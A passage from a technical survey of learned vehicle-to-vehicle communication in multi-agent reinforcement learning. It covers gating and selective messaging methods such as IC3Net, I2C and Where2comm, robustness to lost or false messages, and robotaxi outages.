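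The gate therefore closed when sending messages harmed the sender. The reward included no penalty for using airtime, so a cooperative team had no reason to send less. Singh and colleagues recommend fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks to speed up training, and they fixed it open in the traffic junction task, so IC3Net saved no messages there. Its success rate on the hard junction was 72.4 percent, against 50.2 percent for CommNet, but this gain came from rewarding each car individually instead of giving all cars the team's average reward.

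To save airtime, designers could subtract a small penalty from a car's reward each time it sends a message. This could be dangerous when cars have individual rewards, because a car that is penalized for sending a warning but gains nothing from another car's safety would learn not to send it. The penalty works as intended only if the sender also shares in the receiver's reward.

*When to Communicate* (2026) criticises IC3Net's gate as a black box that does not explicitly represent uncertainty, and bases its own gate on how far agents' beliefs diverge. In driving, such a gate would open when the third car has seen a vehicle that the ego car does not expect, and close when the two cars agree.

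### I2C: asking only the cars that matter

A car can also choose whom to listen to, as IntNet's scheduler and CALL's range rule do in different ways. Ding, Huang and Lu (2020), in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, base the choice on how much one agent's action should change another's. In their system, I2C, the effect of car j on car i is

Iᵢⱼ = KL( P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, o) ‖ P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢⱼ, o) ).

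The first distribution is car i's action probabilities given all the other cars' actions, and the second leaves out car j's action. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ and is zero if they are identical. Both distributions come from the critic used in training, with higher probabilities for actions that have a higher estimated reward.

Suppose car A should go with probability 0.9 if it takes car B's action into account and 0.5 if it does not. The divergence is

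0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37.

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.88, the effect is only 0.002. During training, I2C marks each pair of cars as worth connecting if the effect exceeds a threshold. A small network then learns to predict this mark from car i's own observation and car j's identity. At execution time, car i sends a request to the cars this network selects, and they reply with their observations.

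In a test where seven agents had to spread out over seven landmarks, the choice of partners mattered more than the amount of communication. The average reward was −0.73 with I2C and −1.08 when agents communicated with every agent they could see. When agents chose partners at random and sent about as many messages as with I2C, the average was −1.30, close to the −1.26 for a method without messages. I2C agents contacted over 80 percent of the visible agents early in a run, while they were settling on targets, and about 10 percent at the end.

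For the traffic junction, Ding and colleagues added I2C to TarMAC, so that each car decides at every step whether to request messages from all the others or from none. Communication fell by nearly 34 percent on the medium junction and 37 percent on the hard one. Success rose from 97.60 to 97.92 percent on the medium junction and from 89.24 to 92.17 percent on the hard one. Random variation across the 10,000 test runs accounts for only about 0.3 points, but the paper does not show how much the results vary between training runs. Cars requested messages mostly as they approached or crossed a junction.

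On a broadcast radio, much of this saving would disappear, because a sender can stay silent only if no other car wants its message. If nine receivers each independently skip a request 37 percent of the time, all nine skip in only about one step in 7,700. If senders replied to each request separately, ten cars would transmit about 57 messages per step, compared with 10 broadcasts, so a method that cuts the number of links by a third can increase airtime.

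### One method, two very different scores

Ding and colleagues also retrained IC3Net on the junctions, and their success rates differ widely from those first published. The table gives both sets of rates in percent. The original study had two versions without communication, and the table shows the better one.

| Method | Medium, Singh and colleagues | Medium, Ding and colleagues | Hard, Singh and colleagues | Hard, Ding and colleagues |
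|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 3.4 | 79.19 | 47.0 | 48.10 |
| IC3Net | 89.3 | 78.08 | 72.4 | 40.47 |
| TarMAC | not tested | 97.60 | not tested | 89.24 |

In the first study, communication raised success on the medium junction by 86 points. In the second, IC3Net's communication made almost no difference, and on the hard junction IC3Net did worse than cars that exchanged no messages.

Ding and colleagues attribute the lower scores of IC3Net and TarMAC to heavier traffic and restricted vision. These conditions can't fully explain IC3Net's results, because the cars in the original study could not see each other either, and cars without communication did far better on the second study's medium junction than on the first's. Differences in training may also have contributed. I2C's gain over TarMAC is meaningful because both ran under the same conditions. Neither 72.4 nor 40.47 is a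 sound basis for ranking IC3Net against a system from another paper.

### Choosing senders by what they have seen

COOPERNAUT picks its three senders at random, so it may miss the only car that has seen the danger. *Selective Communication* replaces the random choice with two rounds of messages:

1. List: each of six nearby cars detects objects and sends the centre positions of up to 50 of them.
2. Score: the ego car counts how many of these positions are more than half a metre from every object it has detected itself.
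3. Request: the ego car asks the three cars with the highest counts for their features.

A list takes at most 50 × 2 × 4 = 400 bytes. At ten lists a second each, the six cars together add only about 0.2 Mbit/s to the load. The method is meant to make better use of the same three messages and does not reduce the amount of data.

The average success rate over COOPERNAUT's three scenarios rose from 84.0 to 85.6 percent, and the collision rate fell from 13.4 to 12.3 percent. The improvement in success could be due to chance (p = 0.066). Choosing from ten cars instead of six raised success to 86.4 percent and lowered collisions to 11.1 percent, with almost no extra data. Nearby cars may often have the same blocked view as the ego car, which would explain why a larger pool helps.

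Unlike AutoCast, the method ignores how relevant an object is to the ego car's path, so a car that can see eight parked vehicles behind the ego car gets a higher score than a car that can see only one approaching vehicle.

### Where2comm: sending parts of the map

A feature map covers the whole scene, although most of it may be empty road. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Where2comm*, let each car send features only for selected cells of an overhead grid. A detector first gives each cell a confidence C between 0 and 1 that it contains an object. The receiver j sends a request map, R = 1 − C, which is high wherever it has not detected anything. The sender i then ranks the cells by

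Cᵢ × Rⱼ

and transmits the features of as many top-ranked cells as the data limit allows. In the first round, before any requests have arrived, it ranks them by its own confidence alone. With two rounds, about 20 percent of the data goes to the first and 80 percent to the second.

If the third car detects the approaching vehicle with a confidence of 0.9 and the ego car's confidence is only 0.1, the cell scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A parked car that both detect with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.09. A possible cyclist that both detect with a confidence of 0.4 scores 0.24. The rule therefore prioritizes clear detections that the receiver lacks, and may drop weak evidence that the two cars could have combined.

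It also omits cells where the sender is confident that the road is empty, because they score as low as cells the sender cannot see. In the hidden-car example, however, most of a message's value can come from reliable confirmation that the road is clear.

In the headline result, on simulated camera data, messages averaging 51 bytes gave a detection score of 40.1, slightly above that of V2X-ViT, which used 100,000 times as much data. A car without messages scored 22.7. But 51 bytes hold only 12 numbers, and the byte count leaves out the positions of the cells and the confidence map that must be sent with the features. Some of the gain may also come from differences between the networks.

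Recordings from a real car and a roadside unit show a less favourable trade-off. Hu and colleagues report message sizes as powers of two, which are converted to bytes in the table. The strict score requires detections to match an object's true position and shape more closely.

| Features sent | Time at 7.2 Mbit/s | Detection score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0 | 43.6 |
| 2.7 kB | 3 ms | 51.0 | 39.1 |
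| 49 kB | 54 ms | 51.0 | 39.1 |
| 134 kB | 149 ms | 53.5 | 40.7 |
| 299 kB | 332 ms | 58.5 | 44.5 |
| 1.5 MB | 1.7 s | 63.5 | 48.8 |
| 6.5 MB (everything) | 7.2 s | 63.7 | 48.9 |

Sending only selected regions gives almost the full score with a quarter of the data. But a message sent with every lidar sweep can't exceed 90 kB, and at 49 kB only about 7 percent of the gain remains. By the strict score, the messages that fit score worse than sending nothing. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

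More recent methods choose what to send by other criteria, such as how much a cell has changed (Mirror-JEPA) or how much attention a token receives (LACO). Even after this selection, only the SimLingo version of LACO comes close to 90 kB per message.

### The rare message that prevents a crash

All these methods learn or apply a general rule about which messages are useful. Such a rule may discard a kind of message that is almost always useless but occasionally prevents a crash.

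The hidden-car example, where a safe turn is worth 1 and a collision −10, shows when this happens. Suppose a hidden car is coming in only 1 percent of turns. Without messages, the ego car should go, which yields an average of 0.89. A truthful report raises the average to 0.99. The report is therefore worth 0.10 per turn on average, although it is worth 10 in the turns where it prevents a collision. Now suppose each message carries an airtime penalty of 0.20.

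If the receiver decides when to request a message, it has to do so in every such turn or in none, because its own observation is the same with and without the hidden car. The average benefit of a request doesn't justify the bandwidth, so a receiver trained on average reward learns not to make one. I2C's network has this weakness. If the third car's action matters in only 1 percent of similar-looking situations, the network learns to predict a 1 percent chance that a request is worthwhile.

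If the sender decides when to transmit, it can stay silent unless it has seen the car. The average penalty is then 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 per turn, far less than the gain of 0.10. A gate at the sender, as in IC3Net, can therefore keep the rare warning, provided the ego car can rely on silence to mean "clear". A smaller problem is that IC3Net's gate depends on the previous step's hidden state, so it can open only one step after a new danger is detected.

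Chen and colleagues designed LACO's token scores to preserve rare cues, but they tested the selection only with average driving scores, which can hide a few additional crashes in rare situations.

The other evidence is also indirect. I2C cut messages on the hard junction and reduced failures from 10.8 to 7.8 percent, but conflicts between cars are routine there, so the result is weak evidence about rare ones. Where2comm's detection scores count every object equally, so they don't single out the important ones. *Selective Communication* comes closest to a direct test, because the outcome of many of its runs depends on a hidden vehicle. With six cars to choose from, collisions rose from 4.5 to 6.2 percent in overtaking but fell in the other two scenarios. The increase is one or two of 81 runs, too few to show that the selection dropped important messages.

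Researchers could test this directly by training policies on traffic where hidden dangers are rare, then comparing full and reduced communication in runs known to contain a danger. They would also need to log whether the discarded messages included the warning, since a crash can have other causes. Testing in ordinary traffic would require far more runs, about 2,300 per method to reliably detect an increase in collisions from 1 to 2 percent.

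## Fault tolerance: lost, missing and false messages

Even a message small enough for the channel may fail to arrive or may be wrong. Four kinds of fault can occur, each with a different cause and remedy.

| Fault | What the ego car receives | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost packet | Nothing for a moment, then the next message | Interference, a crowded channel |
| Silent neighbour | Nothing from that car at any time | No radio, a broken radio, an incompatible network |
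| Failed server | Nothing from any car, all at once | Power cut, software fault, overload |
| False message | A normal-looking message with wrong content | Faulty sensor, faulty encoder, attacker |

With direct V2V exchange, no single machine handles every message, so if one car's radio breaks, the others can still exchange hidden states. In tests on *CADET* (2026), a platform that reproduces realistic network delays, intentions sent directly between vehicles worked better than cloud-hosted perception when the network was slowest. However, the cars still share a radio channel, and an attacker who floods it can delay or block every message in range. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* used such denial-of-service attacks to produce its delays.

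A policy trained with V2V messages may also drive badly without them. If all the cars run the same encoder, they share its flaws. Suppose each of three cars has a 10 percent chance of missing an approaching motorcycle. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in 0.1 percent of cases. If the errors come from a flaw in the shared encoder, all three miss it in 10 percent of cases, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond one car's report.

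### What silence costs

In the hidden-car example, the ego car wants to turn left, and a hidden car is coming with probability 0.2. A safe turn is worth 1, a collision −10 and waiting 0. A truthful report that always arrives is worth 0.8. Now suppose the radio loses the report with probability p, and the ego car waits whenever it hears nothing. It then gains only when the lanes are clear and the report arrives, so sharing is worth

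0.8 × (1 − p).

Losses make the car slower but never cause a crash.

The previous section described a way to save airtime, in which the third car transmits only when it has seen a vehicle and the ego car reads silence as "clear". If the radio loses the warning, the ego car turns into the path of the hidden car. The value becomes

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × p × (−10) = 0.8 − 2p.

| Messages lost | Value if silence means "wait" | Value if silence means "clear" | Collisions per 1,000 turns if silence means "clear" |
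|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.00 | 80 |
| 100% | 0.00 | −1.20 | 200 |

The last row also applies when no connected car has a view of the lanes. This will be the usual case for years, because most cars have no V2V radio. One remedy is for the third car to regularly send a short message confirming that it is watching the lanes and sees nothing, though this uses some of the airtime that silence saves.

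A network can learn to treat a missing message as a sign that the road is clear, even if nobody designed it to. Many systems replace a missing message with a vector of zeros. In CommNet, most cars' contributions to the average were close to zero because they had nothing important to report. If the only warning is lost, the receiver's input is almost the same as on an empty road.

Repetition helps if losses are independent. With 20 percent loss, the chance that three messages all fail is 0.8 percent. Repetition helps much less if a truck blocks the radio path for several seconds.

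Large messages are more likely than small ones to arrive incomplete. If a packet holds 1,500 bytes, CommNet's 200-byte hidden state fits into one, while COOPERNAUT's 67 kB needs 45. With 5 percent packet loss, CommNet's message arrives complete 95 percent of the time and COOPERNAUT's only 10 percent of the time. The receiver therefore needs a way to use incomplete features. *LR-V2X* (2026) trains a network to rebuild them from the packets that survive and from the ego car's own view of the scene. The ego car's view was the most important input, raising the detection score by 11.62 points. It overlaps with much of what the other car sees, but it helps little in rebuilding features of places the ego car cannot see. LR-V2X's message budget of 128 kB also exceeds the 90 kB that C-V2X can carry between two lidar sweeps.

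### The Waterloo highway study

*Deep Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Bhalla, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley at the University of Waterloo (around 2019), describes an early attempt to teach cars to drive without the messages they had learned to use. At least two learning cars shared a simulated endless highway, modelled as a treadmill of 100 by 100 steps, with at least one aggressive car that could crash into the nearest learning car. Each learning car sensed only the closest other car and could not tell whether it was aggressive. The reward was the distance to that car, with a large penalty for a crash, which also ended the episode.

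The system, MA-MeSN, gives each car three networks:

1. Message: one network turns the car's current observation into a message of at most 2 bytes.
2. Drive: another takes the car's own observation and the other cars' messages, and estimates the value of each action.
3. Remember: a recurrent memory network learns to predict the other cars' messages from the car's own past observations.

The first two train together, and gradients from all the receivers' driving networks shape the messages. The memory network trains alongside them to predict the real messages. When the cars drive without radio, its predictions replace the messages. The messages are discrete codes rather than hidden states, but the same fallback could in principle predict a hidden state.

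Bhalla and colleagues used separate networks for messages and driving because the two tasks could require conflicting updates to shared weights. They measured how much a message reveals about each car's action. The value was 0.18 for the sender's action and 0.41 for the receiver's, so the messages did more than indicate the sender's next action.

Over 20 training runs, the cars earned at least 263 percent of the reward of cars using DIAL or five rounds of iterative message sharing, the study's name for CommNet's averaging. In the abstract of *Deep Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a thesis on the same work, Bhalla instead describes the reward as at least 263 percent "higher than" theirs, which would mean at least 3.63 times as much instead of 2.63. Either way, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separate networks, because DIAL's messages came from the previous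 time step and iterative message sharing was trained without the gradually harder lessons that, according to Bhalla and colleagues, it needs to learn efficiently.

The cars had come to depend on their messages. Replacing the messages with white noise cut the average reward by 57 percent, from 746.8 to 319.07.

The paper shows the fallback's reward only as a learning curve and gives no figure for the loss. It also reports that cars with the memory network earned more than cars that had learned independently. The thesis abstract calls the fallback's effect "minimal". The nearest published number is for a different fallback. *Training Cooperative Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bhalla, Subramanian and Crowley, 2019) reports that a policy without messages, trained to imitate the finished MA-MeSN policy, achieved "86.6% accuracy" compared with it. That paper does not define accuracy,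 but if it means reward, this fallback lost 13.4 percent.

A memory network can predict only what the car's own history implies, and in the hidden-car example that history is the same whether or not a car is coming. At best, the network can make the ego car wait, which prevents a crash but recovers none of the 0.8 that the real message was worth.

### Training with random message dropout

A simpler way to prepare a policy for missing messages is to remove some during training. Kim, Cho and Sung (2019), in *Message-Dropout*, replace each incoming message mⱼ with

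bⱼ × mⱼ,

where bⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. A message disappears completely or not at all, and the agent's own observation always stays. With nine senders, training can cover 2⁹ = 512 combinations of present and missing messages, including the one with no messages. At execution time, the network multiplies the weights on incoming messages by 1 − p, because more messages now arrive than it was used to in training.

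In the main test, six or eight pursuers tried to surround two evaders on a grid, and the agents' messages were their complete observations. Pursuers trained with dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.3 caught the most evaders even when every message arrived in the test, so dropout helped with learning as well as with faults. With eight pursuers, agents trained on all messages did worse than agents that never communicated, which the researchers attribute to the large number of inputs.

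The researchers then broke links after training. With half the links broken, agents trained with dropout did better than agents trained on all messages and agents trained without messages. With all links broken, they still did better than agents trained on all messages but worse than those trained without messages, so dropout had reduced their dependence on messages but not removed it. If long outages are likely, a car might do better to switch to a separate policy trained to drive alone.

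Dropout showed a similar trade-off in tests of vehicle detection. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) combines a car's sensor data with object data received by radio, and varies how many surrounding vehicles send such data. A detector trained without dropout scored 0.69 when all vehicles were connected and 0.34 when a quarter were. Dropping 25 percent of the received objects in training raised the second score to 0.44. Higher dropout rates made the detector less sensitive to missing messages but lowered its best score. The first cars with such a system would have few connected neighbours, so their performance in those conditions would matter more than the best score.

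### Policies for any level of communication

Hybrid execution requires policies to work at any level of communication without knowing the level in advance. *Centralized training with hybrid execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, adds a matrix C to the Dec-POMDP, where Cᵢⱼ is the probability that agent i receives agent j's observation in a given step. Execution ranges from decentralised, when every off-diagonal entry is 0, to fully shared observations, when every entry is 1.

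Their method, MARO, trains a recurrent network to predict how all the agents' observations will change:

oₜ₊₁ = oₜ + Δₜ.

Each agent runs its own copy of the prediction model. When another agent's observation is missing, the model uses its prediction instead and bases the next prediction on it. The Waterloo memory network uses only the car's own observations, so it cannot use the last message that arrived.

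The researchers tested four learning algorithms on six tasks and drew a new communication level between 0 and 1 for each episode. The table gives the average rewards (higher is better) for one of the algorithms, QMIX, on four tasks.

| Task | Own observations only | Trained on all messages, zeros for gaps | Message dropout | MARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent knows the target, the other knows both agents' positions | −62.2 | −67.4 | −29.2 | −28.8 |
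| Two agents, each knowing one coordinate | −177.8 | −201.2 | −157.2 | −145.7 |
| Four agents, each knowing one coordinate | −1,132.6 | −1,146.4 | −1,024.6 | −850.0 |
| Gathering food | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Agents trained on complete messages did no better than agents without messages in any of these tasks, and clearly worse in some, even though half of the messages arrived on average. This is the most direct evidence that sharing can make agents dependent on messages.

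MARO matched or beat every alternative in 22 of the 24 combinations. Both exceptions were in the food-gathering task, where it did poorly when few messages arrived. Its policy had trained on real observations and never needed to rely almost entirely on predictions. Adding dropout to its training raised the score in the table from 0.44 to 0.60, but dropout did not help in every task.

Santos and colleagues also added a flag to the dropout method that marks each message as present or missing, so that the method could distinguish a missing message from a message of zeros. With another algorithm, MAPPO, the flag improved the reward in the two-agent coordinate task from −181.1 to −163.5. In many other cases it made little difference.

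None of the tasks involves driving, and each result comes from three training runs. The tests also assume that every message arrives in the first step, which gives the predictor a complete starting point. A car that comes within range of an intersection during an outage has no such starting point, and without earlier information about the hidden car, it cannot predict where that car is now.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly refines these methods. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) trains policies on a model of the expected link. Designers can estimate the model from measurements if conditions are stable, or train on a wide range of conditions if they are not. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) trains the predictor to prioritize what matters for the policy's decisions. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent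 Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026), which is about underwater and underground robots, points out that reusing the last message works better for short delays than for long gaps, and that methods trained on lossy links generally require designers to anticipate the conditions.

### Packet loss in driving tests

Fan and colleagues tested reusing the last message when a new one is lost, at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. The connected half of the 90 vehicles exchanged conventional position records and "stop" or "go" intentions ten times a second. The researchers dropped 10 to 50 percent of the position records without changing the trained policy. Completion and collision rates barely changed, but crossings took longer, by roughly one to two times the normal variation between episodes. Dropping up to half of the intentions had even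 less effect.

Removing the intentions altogether did much more harm, raising the collision rate from 0.10 to 1.22 percent and reducing the share of vehicles that got through from 97.53 to 90.77 percent. Cars need about 4 seconds to reach the stop line, which allows about 40 updates. Even if half of the messages are lost independently, the chance of a car going a full second without receiving one is about 1 in 1,000. The experiment therefore shows that the cars tolerate scattered losses, but not that they would tolerate an outage of several seconds.

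When human-driven cars behaved aggressively and made sudden manoeuvres, the collision rate rose to 8.42 percent, higher than under any packet loss tested.

*SwarmDrive*, in which cars share language messages at an intersection with a blocked view, was more sensitive to losses. It reports that success fell from 95.3 percent without losses to 90.6 percent with 10 percent loss, 85.9 percent with 20 percent and 76.9 percent with 40 percent. This is close to the straight-line decline in the hidden-car example when silence means "wait". In a separate simulation where adding cars made the channel less reliable, losses rose from 0.6 percent with two cars to 18.6 percent with eight, and the best results came with three or four cars.

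High loss rates are realistic. Cui and colleagues measured losses below 5 percent for C-V2X, but Wu and colleagues recorded 38 percent in a test where the channel had enough capacity for the data. The losses varied over time because of interference, competition for the channel and the vehicles' movement.

Some systems keep a complete policy for driving alone. DH-VLM's car falls back on its own plan when guidance is missing, and Song and colleagues report stable planning on recorded data across a wide range of packet loss rates. CoSel can also drive without messages, and in closed-loop tests by Li and colleagues, it drove better with only the car's own detections than CoDriving did with shared information.

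A policy that plans several steps ahead can also tolerate gaps between messages. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), four robots planned short sequences of actions and refined them whenever messages were available. They reliably reached their goals without collisions when communication was off 75 percent of the time, but performance fell clearly at 95 percent.

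### False messages

A false message has incorrect content, which can come from an attacker, a broken sensor or a flawed encoder. A digital signature can prove which car sent the message, but not that its content is true. An accurate hidden state can also mislead a receiver that mistakes the sender's situation for its own, but that is a separate problem.

The harm depends on the direction of the error. Suppose that, with probability f, the ego car's only informant is a faulty car that always reports an approaching vehicle. The ego car then waits unnecessarily, and following the reports is worth 0.8 × (1 − f), the same as if the messages had been lost. If the faulty car always reports "clear", following the reports is worth

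(1 − f) × 0.8 + f × (−1.2) = 0.8 − 2f,

the same as when a policy reads silence as "clear". The ego car should ignore its informant once f exceeds 0.4.

Experiments confirm that bad messages can be worse than none. *V2X-WAM* combines a car's features with roadside features and uses a learned check to reduce the influence of features that do not match in space or time. On recorded data, its average path error was 1.11 metres without roadside features, 0.97 metres with roadside features and the check, and 1.22 metres with roadside features but no check. Removing the check also raised the collision rate from 0.01 to 0.10 percent. The features in this test were imperfect rather than deliberately false, so it provides little evidence about attacks.

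Stored information can cause similar harm. In *APLaW-V2X* (2026), cars keep a memory of the compressed features they have received. The planning score was 90.91 with this memory and 90.60 with only current messages. When the researchers replaced the memory's contents with wrong ones, the score fell to 89.69. That drop was about four times as large as the gain from using the memory, although both effects were small.

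Tests with random errors may also understate the danger of false messages. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) includes a test that adds random noise to one sender's features, with a standard deviation three times that of the features. An attacker who knows the network could instead look for a much smaller change designed to make the detector miss one particular vehicle.

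Checks that rely on agreement between cars can remove true warnings as well as false ones. If nine cars send a value and one falsely sends 1 while the others send 0, the median removes the false value. But in the earlier example, the car sending 1 was the only one that had seen the danger, and the median would remove its warning too. A hidden danger is often visible to only one connected car, so there may be nothing to check its report against.

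Because a false "clear" does more harm than a false warning, a partial solution is to accept a warning from a single car but require two cars to confirm that the lanes are clear. Suppose two cars can see the lanes, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being faulty and always reporting "clear". Relying on one car is worth 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.40. Going only if both report "clear" is worth 0.8 − 2 × 0.2² = 0.72. The second report doesn't help if both cars run the same flawed encoder.

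This rule is easier to apply to object lists than to hidden states, which do not separate warnings from reports of empty lanes. CoSel limits the damage in another way, by using shared detections only to choose among the candidate paths from the car's own planner. A false object may make the car slow down unnecessarily. If a report omits an object, the car keeps the plan it would have chosen without that report, provided that the report does not cancel the car's own detections. A safety filter like the one in RSR-RSMARL could add protection if it ran on the car's own sensor data, but it could not detect a car hidden from those sensors.

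### Robotaxis that stopped without remote help

A remote service can fall behind when many cars need it at once, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A power cut turned off traffic signals across much of the city, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. CNBC reported that Waymo suspended its service during the outage. The company said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

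Cruise, another operator, had similar problems earlier. Wired reported that nearly 60 of its cars in San Francisco stopped over a 90-minute period in June 2022 after losing contact with a company server. In August 2023, about ten of its cars blocked streets in the city's North Beach. Cruise said a music festival had strained the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars.

These cars did not share hidden states, so the cases show only their dependence on a remote service. Direct V2V exchange would not have the same central bottleneck, but a blocked or crowded channel could still stop many cars in one area from communicating.

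In the hidden-car example, waiting is worth 0 because it delays only one car. But the cases also show that when dozens of cars lose their messages for the same reason and all wait at once, they can block the road for everyone, including emergency vehicles. A fallback for a whole fleet therefore has to let cars keep moving safely on their own sensors, for example by creeping forward until they can see the lanes, or at least let them pull over.
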